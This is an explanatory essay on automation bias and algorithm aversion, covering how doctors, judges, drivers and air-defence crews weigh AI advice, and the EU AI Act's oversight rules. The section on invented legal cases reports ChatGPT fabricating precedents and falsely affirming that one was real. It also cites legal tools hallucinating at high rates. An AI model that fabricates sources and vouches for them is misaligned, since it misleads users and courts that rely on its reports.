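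The 7% figure understates how persuasive the AI's errors were, because it is calculated over all images, including those on which the AI was right. But it may also count changes that the AI didn't cause. Experts can give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse, with an average error of 27.8 points under the time limit and 19.4 without it.

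Two more studies used the errors of real models. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), physicians classified deposits in the neck arteries from written reports. Junior physicians got 33 of 800 readings (4.1%) right alone and wrong with help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, mostly on borderline cases. But the model reduced their most common mistake from 88 cases to 21, so it seems to have prevented considerably more errors than it caused.

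In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), pathologists completed 920 reviews with AI help and missed a diagnosis in 35 of them. The AI-induced errors came from only six cases, all of which had low AI confidence scores. A display that highlighted low scores might have prompted a second look at these cases without slowing the rest of the work.

### Right advice that doctors reject

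Doctors can be good at spotting dangerous advice and still reject a lot of safe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose drug doses for six patients with sepsis, saw an AI recommendation for each and said whether they would stop the system from carrying it out. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are counted. When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, doctors changed their dose only 5% of the time.

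These results are much better than the radiologists', probably in part because the unsafe doses were extreme and easy to recognise. The doctors were also under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients.

However, they also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. This may do little harm when the doctor's own dose is safe too, since nobody knows the ideal treatment for an individual patient with sepsis. But if only 1% of recommendations were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 287 safe recommendations for every eight unsafe ones. Staff might eventually ignore the system or switch it off.

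Rejecting advice did more measurable harm among the 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant and could revise each answer after seeing AI advice whose accuracy the researchers controlled. The advice raised their accuracy by only one percentage point.

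In 1,384 cases, a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of them, or 10%. In another 569 cases, the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and dermatologists gave up the right answer in 82. The net gain was 57 correct answers out of about 5,350. If they had always followed the advice, the net gain would have been 815, raising their accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Participants saw only images, and no patient was at risk, so they may have had less reason to reconsider their answers than they would in a clinic.

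Radiologists may gain little from AI because of how they combine its predictions with their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions and their own judgments as independent evidence, although both were based largely on the same image.

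Suppose a radiologist considers a disease as likely as not before seeing the scan, and a shadow on the scan raises that estimate to 80%. The AI also gives 80%. If the two estimates were based on independent evidence, the combined probability would be 94%. If both are based on the same shadow, it should stay near 80%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the mistake of giving it too little weight, but could make them more likely to count the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude in an August 2026 version of their paper that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together.

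A trial with an older language model also showed almost no benefit from AI help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians diagnose written cases with their usual reference sources, and gave half of them access to GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but Sánchez points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

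### Where AI advice has helped

Physicians do change their minds when they get a model's advice directly. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with another 50 physicians. They watched an actor describe mild breathlessness and an odd, tired feeling after a walk. They answered four questions about what to do, saw or asked for GPT-4's advice, and could then revise their answers. To test whether the AI would worsen bias, half of the physicians were shown a white male actor and the other half a Black female actor.

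After receiving the advice, physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the male patient and from 63% to 80% for the female patient. Much of the gain came from a question whose right answer was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of physicians had answered it correctly at first. The improvements were almost equal for the two patients, so the advice did not appear to increase bias.

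The trial used only one patient's case and had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI. GPT-4 also received a written description of a subtle change in the patient's heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot the change themselves. By May 2024, later versions of ChatGPT sometimes answered the emergency question wrongly. A physician who had learned from this case to trust ChatGPT could then have received worse advice from a later version about the same patient.

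The evidence of benefit is stronger in cancer screening because it comes from large trials with real patients. Researchers in MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

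If radiologists had relied too much on the AI, more cancers might have appeared between screenings. These cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, so the trial gave no sign of such harm. AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with no increase in the share of healthy women who received a false alarm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have harmed the women.

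These gains don't rule out automation bias. Sánchez also describes a small study in which 10 British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers caught 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. If an AI misses 10% of all cancers, an effect of this size would lower the overall detection rate by 3.2 percentage points. A gain of 4 points on the other 90% of cancers would outweigh that. Screening with AI can therefore help women on average while making doctors worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses.

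AI also helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they didn't. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the additional growths found in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer.

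Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in these tasks than in open-ended diagnosis because its advice is easier to check. A doctor can look again at a marked spot in a second or two, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the maze experiments, in which people rejected more wrong advice when they could check it easily.

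### Whether expertise protects

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice but isn't enough on its own. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. The two groups did about equally well when it was right, so the very experienced radiologists were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more sceptical.

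In other studies, experienced doctors seem to rely less on AI in general. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.51, and experts with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. More experienced dermatologists also relied less on AI, which was a disadvantage when its advice was usually better than their first answer.

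The most striking figures on expertise come from very small samples. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each judged four children's records, two of them with AI support. When the AI was wrong, trainees never reached the right diagnosis and fully trained clinicians reached it 67% of the time, but only ten decisions involved wrong advice. The fully trained clinicians were also less accurate when the AI was right (56%) than when it was wrong, probably by chance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) likewise reports a strong protective effect of training in breast imaging, based on only 20 trainee doctors.

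Junior doctors can make up for some of their inexperience by asking for help. In the intensive care simulation, they asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Junior doctors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations, and senior doctors 91%. On a real night shift, however, there may be no senior colleague to ask.

A hospital also can't solve the problem by giving AI only to experts, because experts gain less from it. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 67,700 diagnostic evaluations, found that AI improved the accuracy of clinicians at every level of training. Dermatologists improved the least, and non-specialists such as family doctors the most.

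### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on AI for long enough might become worse at working without it, and then worse at noticing its mistakes. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

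The decline is large enough to matter, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so AI may not have caused it. For example, doctors might have started using AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the others. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last or get worse.

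If the decline is real, the harm depends on how often doctors still work without AI. In the two randomised colonoscopy trials, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A clinic whose detection rate without AI fell by 6 points would still find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of its colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because the studies involved different doctors and patients. The decline would not affect routine results at a clinic that used AI for every examination, but the clinic would be more vulnerable if the system failed or an update made it worse.

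### When overruling AI becomes a legal risk

Fear of a lawsuit can also make a doctor follow AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided against the radiologist. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided against the radiologist. In both cases, jurors were more lenient when the AI had also found nothing wrong.

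Jurors have some reason to blame a doctor more for ignoring a warning than for missing something without one. But how much a warning should count depends on how often the system raises false alarms. About 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, so a doctor who dismissed one without looking at the patient would usually have been right. Fewer mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, which suggests some of those who didn't know it had overestimated the AI.

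Jurors also see a biased sample of the disagreements between doctors and AI. A radiologist who correctly overrules 100 false alarms will not be sued over any of them, but may end up in court over the one real bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist dismissed. Doctors who know this may follow up warnings they have good reason to think are false.

Suppose a follow-up scan costs $1,000, including the patient's time and worry, and a missed disease causes $200,000 of harm. A follow-up scan is then worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 0.5%. Now suppose the AI flags 1,000 patients whose scans the radiologist thinks are normal, and three of them have the disease. Follow-up scans for all 1,000 would not be worthwhile, because they would cost $1 million and prevent $600,000 of harm. But if the radiologist expects an additional personal loss of $200,000 for each disease missed after an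 AI warning, the same scans would seem to prevent $1.2 million of losses. The radiologist would then order all of them, although neither the AI's accuracy nor the patients' risk has changed.

Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, but Sánchez calls the idea that AI increases it an untested hypothesis. Mock jurors who consider two tragic cases may also decide differently from a real jury that hears expert witnesses. There are few legal precedents, though the first cases may come soon. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

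The law could also discourage doctors from relying on AI. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who never uses AI leaves no record of having ignored its advice. The risk a doctor fears most may depend more on recent court decisions than on the software's accuracy.

Bernstein and colleagues found that doctors could reduce their legal risk by double-checking AI results, if they have time. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. The American Medical Association wants laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and that require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Performance data could help both doctors and jurors judge how much weight to give a warning. Protecting doctors from liability is riskier, because it would ease the pressure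 to follow AI but could also weaken their incentive to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in experiments that people who were accountable for their accuracy followed wrong advice less often.

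## Consequences in courts, vehicles and military decisions

A dermatologist can learn from a biopsy that a diagnosis was wrong, but a judge who keeps someone in jail cannot learn whether that was a mistake, because nobody finds out what the person would have done if released. Drivers often learn of their car's mistakes too late to steer, and an air-defence crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire.

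### Judges and risk scores

Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. By 2019, courts in 28 US states used them in sentencing, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019). Most of the scores come from checklists, far simpler than a neural network, that add up points for age, past convictions and similar facts.

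Stevenson and Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced in July 2002 for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft or fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the judge's form recommended an alternative punishment, which the judge could refuse.

Judges rejected the recommendation for more than half of the defendants with a ticked box. Only 44% avoided jail or prison or received a shorter jail term instead of prison, compared with 16% of defendants without a ticked box. The score still had some influence. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, although the two groups had nearly the same risk.

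Economists had hoped that risk scores would bring large gains. In one simulation, using an algorithm to decide whom to detain before trial cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. In Virginia, judges gave high-scoring defendants longer sentences and low-scoring defendants shorter ones, but the overall share of nonviolent offenders behind bars did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time. In the version published in 2024, they again found no detectable gain in public safety or drop in incarceration.

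Some of this behavior reflects a difference in aims, though all of it resembles algorithm aversion. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be spared incarceration than older ones with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises a defendant's score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may fully believe the prediction. The gap between young and older defendants in the chance of incarceration widened by 4 percentage points, but it would have widened by about 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

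Other departures are harder to defend. Among defendants with the same high score and guideline sentence, black defendants were about 3 percentage points less likely to be spared than white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the score had increased racial disparities statewide, but among the half of judges who responded to it most, sentences for black defendants grew by about 17% relative to those for white defendants.

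Judges also did not seem to predict reoffending better than the score did. Their departures from it were unrelated to a second risk estimate that the researchers built from sentencing records, although this test would miss anything a judge noticed in the courtroom that nobody recorded. Even under ideal conditions, predictions of this kind explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, so judges who gave the score little weight were not necessarily undertrusting it.

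### A randomised trial of bail decisions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person without a deposit or require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

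The article covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. The percentages below follow from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended release without a deposit | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Release without a deposit where the formula recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |

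The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. Without the second group, the court could easily have taken the 75.5% figure as evidence that the judge was relying on the recommendation.

It is difficult to measure whether those changes helped, because when the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved without it. The trial addresses this by comparing two similar groups. Suppose that 70 of every 100 arrested people would commit no crime if released without cash bail. If the judge releases 50 of these 70 without seeing the recommendation and 55 after seeing it, unnecessary bail falls from 20 cases to 15. Researchers can't observe the total of 70, but random assignment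 makes it about equal in both groups, so the difference is five whether the total is 70 or 80. They can measure that difference by counting the people in each group who were released without cash bail and committed no crime.

In the trial, the judge made about as many errors with the recommendations as without them. Following the formula in every case would have been harsher, requiring bail from more people who would not have committed a crime. Llama 3, a language model now long outdated, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts about each person.

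The data favoured the judge over the formula only if one unnecessary bail requirement is given at least 1.78 times the weight of one new crime by a released person. At lower weights, the comparison was inconclusive.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarised the full trial for the county. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, court officials released 45% without a deposit when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. Yet people committed new crimes before their cases ended in 28% of cases with scores and 27% of those without. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change either.

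Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in this county. The second is that bail may have little effect on behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would act differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfect score could hardly have reduced crime or missed court dates, though it might still have spared harmless people from having to pay bail.

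The review *Man and Machine* (2026) finds that scoring tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is good evidence that judges do not simply obey a score, but it concerns simple tools. A well-written memo from a language model might sway a judge more than a score does.

Judges may also use a score to protect themselves from criticism. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Virginia had a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet sentences fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, though they could not test this directly. If they are right, a judge could rely on a score without thinking that it predicts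 anything, much as some doctors follow AI because they fear a lawsuit.

### Invented cases in legal filings

Lawyers' use of language models has produced much clearer examples of overtrust. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases. When the court demanded copies, Schwartz and LoDuca filed texts that ChatGPT had written.

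Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated cases in this lawsuit. According to Judge Kevin Castel's decision of 22 June 2023, Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. LoDuca had trusted Schwartz. Neither of these apparent checks involved looking up the citations. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, mainly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

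The problem continued despite publicity about the case. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database contained about 712 decisions at the end of that year, some 90% of them written in 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

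The count doesn't show how often lawyers make this mistake or whether they are becoming more careless. It can also rise because more people now use AI for legal work and because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases. The database includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. It leaves out filings in which nobody noticed the invented cases, and nobody has counted the filings in which someone used AI and checked the result.

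Still, skipping this check is hard to justify. Suppose looking up a case takes a few minutes, or $10 of a lawyer's time. Against a $5,000 penalty, the check is worth making whenever the chance that the case is invented exceeds 0.2%, even without counting the harm to the client. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Lawyers may assume that these tools' answers need no checking because the tools search legal documents before they answer.

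An invented case is also easier to catch than a real case that doesn't support the argument, because a search shows whether a case exists, but somebody has to read it to check what it supports. UNC Law Library mentions new court rules that require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist "and are accurately cited", which covers some of these errors too. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to check, so a lawyer may learn of a mistake within weeks, whereas a doctor has no opponent looking for a wrong diagnosis.

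### Drivers who stop watching the road

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5.

In an ordinary car, a driver who stops paying attention soon drifts out of the lane, but a car that steers itself usually stays in it. A driver who glances at a phone without incident has some reason to think that such glances are safe, and each further glance seems to confirm it. If the system needs help once in 5,000 miles and the driver uses it for 40 miles a day, failures will be about four months apart on average. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels about 156 metres during a five-second glance, so the driver may have no time to correct the first serious failure.

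In a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 70 miles an hour. The driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone, neither braked nor steered away. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the system's limitations as well as the driver's distraction and over-reliance on Autopilot. It also criticised how Tesla monitored drivers' attention. The car measured force on the steering wheel, which can show that a driver's hand is there but not where the driver is looking.

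The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use. In 59 of them, it found that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those at least ten seconds before. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, the agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings through a software update. After closing the first investigation, the agency opened a second into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

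These investigations show how drivers failed when they needed to intervene, but not whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. Determining that would require a comparison with similar drivers on similar roads. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use Autopilot as one of their case studies in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, and warn that automation bias can weaken a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

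In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered who was responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida involving Autopilot. George McGee was using the system when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. He accepted that he was at fault but testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

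The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal. The jury evidently thought a company can share the blame for a driver's overtrust, though one verdict sets no general rule.

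Driverless cars differ from Level 2 cars because nobody inside has to supervise them, so a passenger who falls asleep in a driverless taxi has made no mistake. People deciding whether to ride in one, and regulators deciding whether to allow it on the road, can use crash rates over many millions of miles. A good safety record for driverless taxis is not evidence that the driver of a Level 2 car can look away, and a driver who confuses the two could easily overtrust the Level 2 car.

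### Advice about whether to kill

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main dangers of military AI come from how people use it, above all from automation bias. Evidence from combat is scarce, so researchers have mostly used simulations.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) describes two experiments in which volunteers had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in ambiguous images. The volunteers made a first choice, received a robot's opinion, which was random, and then made a final decision about whether to kill. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of innocent civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

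According to UC Merced's announcement of the study, the volunteers' first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. They would have done about as well by letting the robot, whose advice was random, make every choice between the two options.

Holbrook and colleagues found that a robot in the room influenced people no more than one on a screen, but making a virtual robot more human-like increased trust modestly. Nobody told the volunteers whether their choices were right, so they could not learn that the advice was worthless. They may reasonably have assumed that researchers would not give them a useless adviser. Trained soldiers using a system they had practised on might behave differently, so the 20-point loss is not an estimate of what would happen in war.

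Experience with AI could in principle reduce automation bias, but a little experience may not. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent also mattered.

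A brief introduction to AI might therefore turn reluctance into overtrust. The experiment can't establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people different amounts of experience, and people who seek out AI may already differ from others. The result still suggests that an army should test how its training affects soldiers' decisions instead of assuming that any training helps.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

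During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

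The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software, as they would need to under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would produce about eight false alarms and nine correct warnings, so nearly half of its missile warnings would be wrong. The same software would deserve far more trust in a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft.

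The army was therefore partly responsible for the crew's overtrust, because it had trained them for a different kind of war from the one it sent them to. With one minute and little other information, the crew could hardly correct for this themselves. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

More human control does not always prevent such mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the US Navy ship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. The Pentagon's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing.

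### Human oversight as a legal requirement

The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent harm from high-risk AI systems partly by requiring human oversight. Article 14 obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
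- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or overrule what it recommends;
- interrupt it safely.

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm each match separately. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

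None of these requirements applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only after a significant change in their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

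Article 14 will mostly affect courts, rather than vehicles or military decisions. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-safety law.

Critics say such rules can create an overseer in name only, who takes the blame for errors without having had a real chance to catch them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, is a partial example. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg while its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. The car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The National Transportation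 Safety Board criticised Vasquez, but also Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

An attentive person in Vasquez's position could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that rarely needed help, a task people are known to do badly. Teaching operators about automation bias is unlikely to change this much, since errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled even physicians trained in AI.

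A heavy workload can also make oversight a formality. An official who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes to read each file and decide. Oversight also depends on whether the reviewer has the authority to overrule a recommendation, as the case of the nurse Melissa Beebe showed.

The objection is weaker where overseers have time, authority and information of their own. The intensive care doctors in the simulated ward stopped most of the unsafe recommendations. The judge in Dane County released people without a deposit in nearly half of the cases where the formula recommended cash bail. Following the formula every time would have been harsher without a clear gain in safety.

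Article 14 requires most of these conditions but does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. A court could test this by including some wrong recommendations in practice cases and counting how many wrong and how many correct recommendations the judges reject. If the judges catch few of the errors, their approval is poor evidence that a recommendation is sound, and holding them solely responsible for the result would be unfair. Shared liability, as in the Miami verdict, would also give the companies that design these systems a reason to care whether people can supervise them effectively.
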